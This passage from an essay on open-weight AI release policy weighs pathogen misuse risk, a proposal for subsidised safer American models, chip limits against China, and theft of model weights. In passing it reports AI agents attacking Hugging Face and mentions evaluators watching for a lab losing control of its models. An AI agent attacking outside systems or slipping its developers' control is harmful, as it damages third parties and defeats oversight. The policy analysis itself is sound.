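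The point about government pressure is strong, especially after the suspension of Fable 5. But Cato's article does not discuss engineered pathogens, which are the main reason Amodei and others think wide access could be worse than restricted access. It also wrongly says that Claude attacked Hugging Face, when the agents were OpenAI's. Cato is right that Hugging Face could use an open model to investigate, but this is a better argument for keeping useful open models available than for releasing every future one.

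### If a developer abroad releases its weights anyway

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American restrictions alone might delay attackers only by the few months Chinese laboratories need to catch up. That delay could be useful, but it would not be a lasting solution.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) concludes that the United States should develop safer open-weight models instead of abandoning the market to China. He proposes that the government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only if their models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also suggests sharing safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

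A safer American model would help businesses that want one, but it would not stop an attacker from choosing the most dangerous model available. Hedlin's plan therefore reduces misuse only if Chinese developers adopt the methods too. The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because the Soviet Union had a strong reason to prevent accidents with its own weapons, while a company that publishes weights suffers little of the harm when a stranger misuses them.

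Hedlin argues more convincingly that if the United States proposed limits on open-weight models while having no leading ones of its own, China might see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. If both countries had such models, their promises in negotiations would be more comparable. There are a few signs that agreement is possible. Z.ai helped write a framework that would suspend some releases, and which also reports that a Chinese national standards committee has recommended clearer rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses. But Z.ai's treatment of GLM-5.3 suggests that these recommendations leave developers a lot of freedom.

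Amodei instead proposes limiting China's supply of advanced chips and stopping large-scale distillation, which might lengthen the time before a foreign developer could release a comparable model. A longer delay would make restrictions at home more useful, but these measures might also make China less willing to cooperate on tests. Another bill described by MeriTalk would ban Chinese models from American government computers. This might protect the government from flaws in the models but would not stop criminals from downloading them.

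A foreign group might also steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there were no confirmed public cases of this as of December 2025, but that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary security improvements would probably take years. If a thief published the weights, every arrangement that relied on keeping them private would fail at once.

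A foreign release would damage some arrangements less than others. Defenders given early access would keep the repairs they had made, and evaluators could still look for signs that a closed laboratory was losing control of its own models. Published safety methods might even become more valuable, because the foreign developer could use them in its next release. A windfall clause might pay out less because a free competitor would reduce the profits the company had promised to share, but customers would gain some of that money through lower prices.
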